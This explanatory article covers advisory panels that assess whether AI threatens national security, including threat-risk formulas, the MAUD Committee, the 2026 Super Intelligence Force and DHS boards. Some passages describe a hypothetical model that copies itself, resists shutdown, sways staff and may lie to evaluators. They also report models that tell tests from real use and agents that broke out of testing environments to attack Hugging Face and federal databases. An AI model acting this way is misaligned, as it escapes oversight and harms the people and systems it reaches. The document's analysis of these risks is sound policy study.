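# Advisory Groups That Assess Whether AI Is a National Threat

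## What a threat-assessment group does

A threat-assessment group is a small body of officials, outside experts or both that advises a government on whether something endangers the country, in what form and how soon. Governments have used such groups to assess atomic fission, germ weapons and computer networks, and now use them to assess artificial intelligence (AI). Some groups publish all their work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), for example, sets out the findings of more than 100 experts. Others report to a few ministers, and the public learns of them years later, if at all.

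All of these groups are advisory, so they give a government findings or recommendations but cannot make binding decisions. They produce threat assessments, which are reasoned judgements of what could harm the country, how, how likely that is and how soon it could happen. Someone with authority then decides what action to take, if any.

Unlike a threat-assessment group, a regulator can compel others to act. Sometimes one agency has both functions. At the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a staff branch reviews a range of intelligence and sends the commissioners its conclusions every year about threats to nuclear sites and materials. The branch only advises the commissioners, who can change the security rules that plant owners must meet.

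An intelligence agency gathers information continuously, much of it secret, whereas an advisory group usually gathers little of its own and reads what agencies, companies and scientists hand over. A testing laboratory measures what a particular AI model can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does work of this kind, and *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for a Washington think tank, recommends that it lead the federal government's work on AI risks. If a laboratory finds that a model can break into banking software, a threat-assessment group starts by asking who would use it for that, against whom, and how much damage would follow.

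A body's name is a poor guide to what it does. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced a "Super Intelligence Task Force" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as mainly organising criminal and civil enforcement, so it is closer to a prosecutor's office than to an advisory group.

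### Threat, hazard and risk

People often use "threat" and "risk" interchangeably, but a threat-assessment panel needs to distinguish them. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon for its analysts (DHS, 2010) defines a threat as anything, natural or man-made, that could harm life, information, operations, the environment or property. It defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, measured by how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. No formula determines exactly when a threat becomes a national one, but it does so when the harm would be more than a company, a city or the people directly hit could absorb, so that the central government has to deal with it.

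For a hostile actor, analysts usually break the threat into capability, intent and opportunity: the skill and resources to do harm, the wish to do it, and access to the target at a moment when an attack could work. The shorthand is

threat = capability × intent × opportunity

The multiplication signs mean that if any one factor is zero, the threat is zero. A friendly state that could black out the power grid but has no wish to do so poses no threat of this kind, and neither does an angry amateur with no skills. The formula isn't literal arithmetic, since nobody measures intent in units.

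Official lists of the factors that make up a threat vary. DHS counts only intent and capability. UK Government Security asks for a rating of each possible actor from "very low" to "very high", with details of motivation, intent and capability. One possible reason for leaving out opportunity is that some attackers can create their own. A glossary from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes the most advanced attackers as having enough expertise and resources to do this. Opportunity therefore mostly follows from capability for a strong state but remains a separate obstacle for a weak group.

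Risk brings in the target and the damage. The usual formula is likelihood times impact, and for attacks DHS splits the likelihood in two:

risk = P(attack attempted) × P(attack succeeds, if attempted) × impact

The first probability measures the threat, and the second measures the target's vulnerability. When there are several possible sources of harm, the analyst adds up the risk from each. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* gives total risk as R = Σ pᵢE(Cᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that an attacker uses biological agent i and E(Cᵢ) is the expected consequence if that happens.

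The DHS lexicon includes a worked example that is relevant to AI, although it isn't about AI. A system can be damaged by an attack or a natural disaster. An attacker tries with probability 0.05, the guards fail to stop him with probability 0.1, and the security equipment fails with probability 0.3, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015. A natural disaster has probability 0.2. The chance of damage from either cause is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or about 0.2012. With these illustrative numbers, an analyst who considered only attacks would report a 0.15 per cent chance of damage when the actual chance is about 20 per cent.

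The formula also has a weakness that DHS itself points out. When people choose whether to attack, the probability of an attack may depend on its consequences, because attackers may prefer targets where an attack would do the most harm. Attackers also adapt, so if one government building is surrounded by barriers, they may turn to the unprotected one next door. The factors are therefore not independent, and a panel can't estimate each one separately and multiply them.

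### Four ways AI could do the harm

The adversary formula is hard to apply to AI because some of the harm that worries governments involves no adversary. Applying both formulas to a hostile state, a criminal, an accident and a loss of control shows the difficulty.

A hostile state is the easiest threat to assess. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers a foreign actor that steals the weights of a powerful model (the files of numbers that make up the trained system). A rival government has an obvious motive, its capability lies in hacking or recruiting insiders, and its opportunity depends on how well the company guards its computers. For the risk formula, intelligence officers can give some estimate of the chance of an attempt, and security engineers of the chance of success. Impact is harder to estimate because it depends on what the thief could do with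 the model that it couldn't do before. Still, this is a case of espionage, which governments have long experience handling.

Another scenario that Wasil and colleagues examine is a criminal who gets around the safeguards of a publicly released model and uses it to help make a biological weapon. A few people have presumably always had the intent, and lack of skill has held most of them back, but the model supplies some of that skill. A release can change the capability of thousands of strangers in a day, so an analyst can no longer look up a criminal's capability in a file, and a list of known dangerous groups would miss most of these people. In the risk formula, the likelihood of an attempt grows with the number of people who have access, and the impact could be mass death even if very few attempts succeed.

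An AI system that controls a power company's switching equipment could accidentally cut off a city's power by misreading a faulty sensor. Nobody would have intended this, so capability, intent and opportunity don't apply. Analysts can still use the risk formula, multiplying the chance of such a fault by the harm the blackout would cause. DHS treats hazards this way, using the word for sources of harm that are not aimed at anyone. For floods and hurricanes, analysts can estimate likelihood from past frequency, but an AI system in a new job has almost no track record. DHS notes that frequencies generally can't give precise estimates for new or rare events, so analysts must rely on subjective probability, an expert's degree of belief.

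Loss of control is the worst fit. It occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it in a way they cannot readily stop. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a company under pressure from competitors lets a new model do much of its AI research. The model can copy itself, resist shutdown and win over employees. It is highly capable, and the company has given it the opportunity by running it internally. Intent is harder to establish, because DHS defines it as a state of mind or a desire to achieve an objective, and it is not clear that a model has either. The evaluators in the scenario see a helpful assistant, but believe they could not tell if it were lying.

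Assessors can avoid the question of whether a machine wants anything by testing for propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers propensities alongside capabilities. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because researchers have found models that can distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it looks. The report concludes that the evidence cannot yet reliably show whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would grow into a loss of control. An analyst using the risk formula must therefore multiply an unknown likelihood by an impact that some scientists place as high as the disempowerment of humanity, and the result mostly reflects the likelihood the analyst assumed.

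The scenario is hypothetical and rests on contestable assumptions, including that AI could greatly accelerate AI research and that methods of control could fall behind. Wasil and colleagues claim only that these assumptions are plausible, but lawmakers have already decided that the possibility needs watching. As *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes, California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) should identify and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. A panel may conclude that loss of control is very unlikely, but it would have to argue for that conclusion, and a mandate (the question, powers and deadline that a government gives a group) limited to hostile actors would not require it to do so.

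### Forms of advisory body

Governments can choose from several kinds of advisory group. The entries below for commissions, science boards and secret committees describe common patterns, but individual groups differ from them considerably.

| Form | Typical size | Duration | Access to secrets | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary commission | Ten to twenty members, plus staff | One to three years | Partial, often through clearances for members | Public report with recommendations, sometimes with a classified annex |
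| Standing science board | A dozen to several dozen members | Indefinite, with changing members | Depends on the study; wide on defence boards | A series of studies, some public |
| Interagency task force | Senior officials from each agency, a few outsiders | Months, often extendable | Wide, through the members' own offices | Report to the head of government, plans for agencies |
| Secret technical committee | A handful to a dozen specialists | Until it answers its question | Full within its subject | Classified report to very few readers |
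| Public international panel | National representatives and often over 100 contributors | Recurring editions | Normally none | Published review of the evidence |

The last row follows the panel behind the International AI Safety Report. The panel that advised Bengio and colleagues had one representative from each of 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU, while the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's page on it notes (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

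The interagency task force least fits the definition of an advisory group, because its members run departments and can act on their own advice immediately. The current American example is the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days for its work, with a possible extension, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (2026). A task force can also seek advice from another group. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's members decided at their first official meeting to ask the president's science advisers for a study of the dangers.

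### Why governments ask now, and the case for asking quietly

The demand in 2026 comes largely from what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, did without permission. Over the summer an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA recounted on 12 November. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) mentions agents that tried to hack into federal databases. By 3 December the White House was offering reassurance about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Its statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), said that recent discoveries by AI companies "do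 not present an immediate and widespread threat." Officials now have real cases of agents attacking networks without authorisation, though none amounts to the runaway system of the 2024 scenario. They also can't rely on their own staff to assess the threat, since, as Egan and colleagues argue, a handful of companies have most of the expertise.

One respectable reason to assess quietly whether AI threatens the nation is to avoid alarming the public. DHS uses the term "social amplification of risk" for what happens when public concern distorts how serious a danger seems, and an official inquiry could start that process before it has found anything. Egan and colleagues fear a public backlash like the one that set nuclear energy back for decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But accidents, not assessments, caused that backlash, so the example supports secrecy less than it might appear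 to, and Egan and colleagues themselves want regular reports to Congress.

The other worry is that if a government announces that AI could decide the balance of power, its rivals and its own officials may take this as a reason to race. Jay Clayton, who chairs the American task force, has already said in public that "the risk of not being first is high." Keeping a finding private at least gives a government time to consider its response before others react. It also keeps dangerous technical details from people who might use them.

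When a group withholds its reasoning, fewer people can catch its mistakes. In the DHS example, the analyst who forgot the natural disaster was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, and any outsider who saw the calculation would have noticed. Some of the agent breakouts of 2026 became known only because independent researchers found them. A citizen who reads the White House sentence about cryptography can't test its conclusion from that sentence alone.

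A partial compromise is to publish a ranking and keep the estimates private. DHS recommends reporting relative risk when the underlying figures are sensitive. In its example, three biological agents have expected deaths of 10,000, 7,000 and 3,000, so the published shares of the total are 50, 35 and 15 per cent. These shares show readers which agent poses the greatest risk but not how large that risk is, because expected deaths of ten, seven and three would give the same shares.

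## How the question and the mandate are set

An advisory group's initial instructions have a large effect on what it finds, and therefore on what it can publish or keep private. Officials usually write these instructions in a charter or terms of reference. The wording determines which dangers the members will study, how far ahead they will look and who can shelve the result.

### The parts of a mandate

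"Is AI a threat?" is a bad question to give a panel because the members could answer yes immediately, as they could for electricity, and nothing they learned later would force them to change their minds. "Could a foreign intelligence service steal this company's model weights within a year?" is better because the answer could turn out to be no. The government can also build assumptions into a question's wording, such as that a danger exists when it asks how to manage one, or that the country's lead is worth keeping when it asks how to keep it.

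Scope is the range of systems, actors and harms that the group may consider. If it is too narrow, it leaves out whole classes of danger, such as accidents, and if it is too wide, a dozen people have to cover everything from chatbots to missile guidance. The scope depends largely on how the technology is defined, and members tend to take that definition from a statute without thinking about it.

The time horizon is the period that the answer covers. Without one, two experts can agree on every fact and still disagree about the conclusion. If a disaster has a constant probability p in any year, the chance of at least one in n years is

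P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly chance of a danger is 2 per cent, the chance that it occurs is about 18 per cent over ten years and about 40 per cent over twenty-five. The same danger is "unlikely" for a minister thinking about the next budget and close to an even chance for one thinking about a generation. For AI, the yearly chance surely isn't constant, because the systems change from year to year, so it is even more important to specify the period.

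The deadline is the date when the group must report, though people often confuse it with the horizon. It mostly determines what evidence the group can use. In four months, members can read existing studies and question companies, but they can't run a year-long experiment. In two years they could run one, but the models they tested might be out of date by then.

The reporting line determines who reads the group's answer first and who can ignore it. A group that reports to one official depends on that official's interest. Requiring it to report to a legislature as well adds readers who may want to use the findings to cause political trouble.

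Many mandates also include a second goal, such as promoting the industry that the group is assessing. This can be reasonable, because governments have to weigh a technology's dangers against its uses. It becomes a problem when the second goal limits which findings members feel free to report.

### A narrow question: the MAUD Committee

Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists that met from April 1940 to July 1941, had the unusually narrow task of determining whether anyone could make a uranium bomb in time to affect the war.

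Physicists had known since early 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Most supposed that a bomb would need tons of uranium, more than any aircraft could carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, reached a different answer in a short memorandum. They calculated how much uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, would sustain an explosion if someone could separate it from the rest.

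A lump of uranium produces neutrons throughout its volume, which grows with the cube of its radius, but loses them through its surface, which grows only with the square. Above a certain radius, then, it gains neutrons faster than it loses them. That critical radius is proportional to the average distance that a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, and this distance is inversely proportional to the cross-section σ, a measure of how big a target each nucleus presents. The mass of a sphere goes with the cube of its radius, so at a fixed density

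critical mass ∝ 1/σ³

Frisch and Peierls had to guess σ, and they calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. Their guess was too high, and critical mass varies with the inverse cube of σ, so halving σ multiplies the uranium needed by eight. But a bomber can carry 50 kilograms as easily as 600 grams, so an error of nearly a hundredfold did not change the conclusion.

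The memorandum went to Henry Tizard, who chaired a government committee on the science of air warfare. He arranged for the physicist George Thomson to lead a small group on the subject. Its early members were James Chadwick, John Cockcroft, Mark Oliphant and Philip Moon. Patrick Blackett, Charles Ellis and the chemist Norman Haworth joined later. Frisch and Peierls, who wrote the memorandum, couldn't join at first because they counted as enemy aliens.

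Thomson's group didn't have to say how such a bomb would affect relations between states, or whether anyone should use it, so the remaining question could be split into parts that laboratories could work on. Chadwick's team in Liverpool measured cross-sections. Franz Simon at Oxford designed a plant to separate uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through fine membranes, and industrial engineers helped estimate its cost.

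In July 1941 the committee concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. It estimated that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Blackett accepted that a bomb was possible but thought the timetable too optimistic, and wanted the work done in the United States. The committee covered uranium as a source of power in a separate report and judged that it would not help in the current war. It could set the subject aside on those grounds only because its question was limited to that war.

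Blackett was right about the timetable. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 held about 64 kilograms of uranium, and the American programme, which also pursued plutonium, cost about two billion dollars. The committee reached the right answer despite its errors about the mass, the cost and the date, though by then Germany had surrendered and only the war against Japan was left. A narrow question helped because the members could see how wrong their inputs would have to be to change the answer from yes to no.

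The committee also had a second goal. Its report pointed to German efforts to obtain heavy water, a material useful for nuclear research, and argued that no country would want to be without such a weapon, even if the war ended before it was ready. This was an argument for racing to build the weapon, but the report also made a technical case that other physicists could check, and did check, without relying on that argument.

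In Washington, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's Uranium Committee, locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to his members. American scientists had been working on a broader question, the military value of uranium research. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Arthur Compton ranked radioactive material to scatter over enemy territory and power for submarines ahead of bombs, which it didn't expect before 1945. Its date was more accurate than the British one, but a list of three possible uses gave nobody a reason to hurry. Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, found out what had happened to the report, and pressed its conclusions on every physicist who would listen. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took them to President Roosevelt, who approved a larger effort. The British group had a clear reporting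 line in London, but in the United States its work depended on whether Briggs took an interest, and then on Oliphant's persistence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The American task force of 2026 started from an executive order that changed the government's vocabulary. The order, which President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order in full, describes it as an attempt to improve the technology's public image at a time when 71 per cent of people in one poll wanted stricter guardrails. The order refers to "limitless opportunities" but doesn't create a task force or call for anyone to assess a danger.

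The change of term from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" does affect scope. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". This covers a bank's credit-scoring program as well as a frontier model. It also fits awkwardly with loss of control, the worry that a system may pursue something no human defined. A sensible lawyer wouldn't exclude a runaway model on that ground, but the wording is poorly suited to a threat assessment. Trump gave his science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition.

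Trump promised an "AI Force" in September, in response to calls for more safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, he said then that the government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry and would look for "BAD" through the existing criminal and civil courts. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). The post tasks the Force with coordinating the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, and says it will protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It doesn't use the words "risk", "threat" or "safety".

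Press reports describe the Force's task, which includes an assessment of AI. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an agency summary of a Wall Street Journal story, says the Force will report on the risks and opportunities of AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), relying on Reuters, adds that it will recommend what role the federal government should play and examine how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI breaches and hacks. The question is roughly what AI's risks and opportunities are and what the government should do, which is so broad that a group could write almost anything in reply. The limit to existing powers also leaves no room for a finding that those powers are too weak to deal with breaches and hacks.

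Four officials lead the Force: Clayton, its chair and the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, although the president's post names neither. Stan reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will help Clayton run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House.

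Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* shows that all four leaders went to law school. Clayton also has an engineering degree, and Michael and Kupor have worked in technology businesses, but none of the four has had a scientific career. The Force therefore has to get its science from people other than its leaders, whereas the people who answered the question on the MAUD Committee could do the physics themselves.

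The president's post said the Force would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. NDTV quotes a somewhat different list, which the White House gave after the first official meeting, on 15 October: model developers, consumer protection groups, civil liberties advocates, industry and the police. Independent scientists are on neither list. The listed groups are there to "inform" the work, so they have no vote on its conclusions.

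At the same meeting the Force adopted its charter, which started the 120-day clock, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, was first to report. Counting from 15 October, time runs out on 12 February 2027 unless the White House grants an extension. The study that the members requested from the president's science advisers, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), is to cover three areas of AI risk:

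- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both civilian and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

This is a better mandate than the one in the president's post. Its three areas can cover hostile states, criminals, and systems that act against their makers' intentions, so the scope isn't limited to enemies. Job losses, which NDTV mentions alongside loss of control as a source of public alarm, don't fit any of the three. Giving the risk report to PCAST also separates, at least formally, the people who describe the danger from those who recommend what to do about it.

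The PCAST report may come too late for the Force to use. NDTV's account of the meeting gives no due date for it. If the report arrives in January, the Force can build on it. If it arrives in March, the Force will already have told the president what the government's role should be. On 3 December, day 49 of the 120, members of the Force met companies that had signed the accord. CNA's summary of the White House statement includes dates for the companies' internal controls but doesn't mention either report. Neither report seems to have appeared by then.

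The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The announcement mentions no report to Congress and no public version. Whether US transparency law applies to the Force is a separate legal question. Under this arrangement, a president can withhold an unwelcome finding, and very few people would know about it for a while.

### Assessing a threat while staying first

The administration has a serious argument for putting both jobs in one body. Falling behind a rival in AI could itself endanger the country, so a panel that looked only at the harm done by American systems would miss part of the threat. After the September meeting with company heads, Clayton said there was a consensus that American leadership in AI was "the most important thing for national security", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. He was more even-handed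 at his confirmation hearing, where CNN reports that he called AI "both an opportunity and a threat".

A rough formula makes the argument easier to judge. Let s be the speed at which American companies develop AI, H(s) the expected harm from their own systems, and L(s) the expected harm from a rival's lead. Then

total risk = H(s) + L(s)

If going faster leaves less time for safety work, H rises with the speed s, while L falls because the rival is less likely to get ahead. The government should want the speed that minimizes H + L. A panel that estimates only H will always recommend going slower, and it will be wrong whenever L is large. On this reading, the mandate should include staying first because the panel needs to estimate both H and L to find the best speed.

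Critics answer that the mandate doesn't leave s open. The president's instruction is to make sure that America continues to lead, which sets the speed high before anyone has estimated H. If members find that H rises steeply near the frontier, they can report it, but they can't recommend slowing down without failing at their other task. The two terms also interact, because a company in a hurry may guard its models badly, and a rival that steals one catches up with little effort. Past some point, more speed could therefore increase L as well.

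The administration also treats its explanation for American leadership in AI as settled. The White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026), an executive order from June, attributes that leadership to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The claim about regulation may be true, but it is a claim about cause and effect that a panel could test, for instance by checking which rules have delayed a model and by how long. Officials who serve the president who signed the order have little reason to start with that test.

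Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, welcomed Clayton's appointment, MeriTalk reports, but said that nobody yet knew what authority the new role would carry, or whether it would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models. He also said that the administration had resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative. These points matter to the critics' case because a group with no stated power to examine models will rely on what companies and their allies in government choose to tell it, but they don't prove bias. Trump, the group's main reader, has called fears about AI a "hoax" and, according to CNN, ranks outpacing China above public concern.

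So far the second goal seems to have narrowed the remedies more than the list of dangers. "Model control" made it onto the agenda, which suggests the leaders weren't simply avoiding awkward subjects. But the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and the Justice Department's related task force has instructions, quoted by Bracewell, to advise on legislation that promotes the technology "without burdensome regulation". One meeting and one memorandum are thin evidence, and the two reports will provide a better test once they exist. The critics will have a strong case if PCAST describes a grave danger that existing law can't reach and the Force still recommends nothing beyond existing law, but they'll have been wrong about how much the pairing mattered if the Force asks for new powers.

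### A mandate written by Congress

Congress had already set a different question for another group, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, it told the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members are senior officers and officials of the department. The committee must report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027, twelve days before the Super Intelligence Force's deadline.

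The committee's subject is AI more advanced than anything that existed when the act passed, including artificial general intelligence, which roughly means a system that can match people at most mental work. Its members must assess how such systems might develop over several time horizons, how far America's adversaries have got, and how humans could keep the ability to override them. Press accounts of the Force's mandate contain no comparable forecasting task. The committee's reporting line is also stronger, because the defence committees will notice if the report doesn't come.

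The mandate is narrower in other ways. It covers the use of AI by the military and its adversaries, so it mostly excludes criminals using chatbots and models that escape control inside private companies. It also has a second goal, because the members must work out how the department should adopt these systems as well as what could go wrong with them. But they can still advise against adoption in a particular case, while an instruction to stay in the lead is harder to advise against.

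The deadline for setting up the committee has passed, but its members may not have met, and the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce their meetings. The department doesn't have to show Congress any work until the January report.

### Four questions in place of one

An official who wanted a usable answer from a group like the Force could replace "is AI a threat?" with something like this:

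1. By the end of 2027, could people without specialist training use a publicly available model to carry out a biological or cyber attack that would be beyond them without it, and how many people could it harm?
2. With the security that leading American companies have today, could a rival state steal a frontier model's weights in the next twelve months, and what could it then do that it can't do with its own models?
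3. If an AI agent in a company or a power utility did something that nobody had authorised, how long would the staff take to notice and stop it, and how much damage could it do in that time?
4. How many months would each proposed safeguard cost American developers, and how much would that delay add to the danger from a rival?

Each of these questions could have a reassuring answer, and somebody can collect evidence on each. For the question about untrained attackers, researchers can give the same harmless stand-in task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and compare the results. For theft, a company can hire skilled intruders to attempt it. The question about unauthorised actions covers both accidents and loss of control, and assessors can answer it with timed tests and a record of past incidents, without establishing intent. Those methods would still miss a model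 that hid its behaviour from the staff, so the assessors would have to include drills in which the agent is told to conceal what it is doing.

The members should also state how wrong their inputs would have to be to reverse each answer, as was possible for the uranium bomb. A minister can worry somewhat less if a model would have to be ten times more useful to a novice before an attack became feasible, though that margin may not last long. If a small error would change the answer, the minister needs to know that before anything else in the report.

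The question about safeguards restates the second goal as a question whose answer can be wrong. Economists and intelligence analysts could answer it better than the people who study the dangers, and they should probably work separately from them, so that nobody lowers an estimate of harm to protect the lead. They would also need to consider safeguards one at a time, because a single figure for "regulation" would hide the differences between them. For example, securing model weights may hinder developers very little and make theft by a rival harder, while a long pause in training could hinder them a great deal.

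## Who sits on the group

A panel with several questions to answer needs several kinds of member, because someone who can judge whether a rival could steal a model's weights probably can't judge whether a novice could grow a pathogen with the model's help. Choosing them involves trade-offs. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them. People who already hold a security clearance (government permission to see classified information, given after vetting) can start at once, but they come from a small circle of officials, former officials and contractors. Vetting can also keep out the people who raised the alarm, as it did at first with Frisch and Peierls in 1940. A famous chief executive gets a minister's attention but has almost no time to read. A panel of like-minded people will agree on a report quickly, but perhaps because nobody thought of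 the objections to it.

### Three boards for AI

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in power grids, pipelines, airlines and other critical infrastructure. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) prints the announcement, which names 22 members, none of them from an intelligence agency. Thirteen ran large companies, ten of them in technology (OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Cisco and Adobe). The other three companies were Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman. The other nine members were three civil rights or digital rights advocates, three serving public officials, two researchers, and the head of Humane Intelligence, a small organisation that tests AI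 systems.

This make-up suited the board's main task of getting infrastructure companies to use AI safely, because a chief executive who agrees to a recommendation can also carry it out. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework developed with the board. The members from outside business had some effect too. After the first meeting, in May 2024, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said that members had described civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. But the board would have been poorly suited to judging whether AI threatens the country, because nearly half its members sold AI or the equipment that runs it, and it planned to meet only four times a year.

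The board's founding notice, DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), let the Secretary dismiss members at will. On 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed, the acting Secretary dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, including this one, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. A spokesperson told The Record that the department would not tolerate committees that pushed agendas against its security mission or the president's programme (*Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board itself with effect from 7 March 2025, a little over ten months after the department had announced it.

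In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers but called it shortsighted to dismiss the old ones before qualified replacements were ready. Someone who had served on or worked with two of the department's other committees predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the new committees would tell the president what he wanted to hear. Nobody can check that prediction for the AI board, because the department didn't appoint a new one.

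A 2020 law provided for the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president on almost everything to do with AI. It lists 25 members who started in April 2022. Twelve worked for technology companies, one for a software trade association and seven for universities, and the rest came mostly from non-profits and the labour movement. Companies held about half the seats, not far below their share on the Homeland Security board, but they sent different people. Google's member was a senior vice president, IBM's its chief privacy officer and Anthropic's one of its co-founders. People at that level can do some of the work themselves. By May 2024 the committee had held 18 meetings and published about thirty documents, on subjects from AI literacy to a system for reporting AI accidents. Its remit was too broad to suit a threat assessment, although it did issue a statement on AI and existential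 risk. Nearly all the members' terms ran out in April 2025, and it is unclear whether the administration has appointed successors.

Britain built something smaller. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) named seven initial members of an expert advisory board:

- two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano
- three security officials: the director of GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security
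- a practising doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard, who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was helping to organise the government's AI summit

No member of the group worked for an AI company at the time, though Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and Clifford had co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups. Bengio works in Canada and Christiano is American, so the government was willing to look abroad for knowledge it lacked at home.

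The British board also didn't have to do the technical work, because the Taskforce hired researchers for that. This arrangement deals with the problem of seniority better than either American body did, since the head of GCHQ can spend an afternoon on a question that staff have spent a month preparing. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the board was still advising it the following May, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It is unclear whether the board still existed when the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

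### Officials above, scientists below

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on atomic energy, including whether to use the bomb against Japan. Its eight members were Stimson, his deputy George Harrison, Truman's representative James Byrnes, an official each from the Navy and the State Department, and three scientists who had become administrators (Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton). A scientific panel of four physicists (Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur) advised the committee, but they weren't members and the committee didn't have to take their advice.

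The argument for two tiers is that using a weapon is a political choice, and physicists have no special right to make it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a version of this argument about AI, drawing on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the analysis of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only quantify a risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He did not keep strictly to this rule himself, since he proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people. In a country of 340 million, that would allow 34,000 deaths a year. An engineer can estimate whether a power station stays under that ceiling but cannot calculate whether 34,000 deaths are acceptable.

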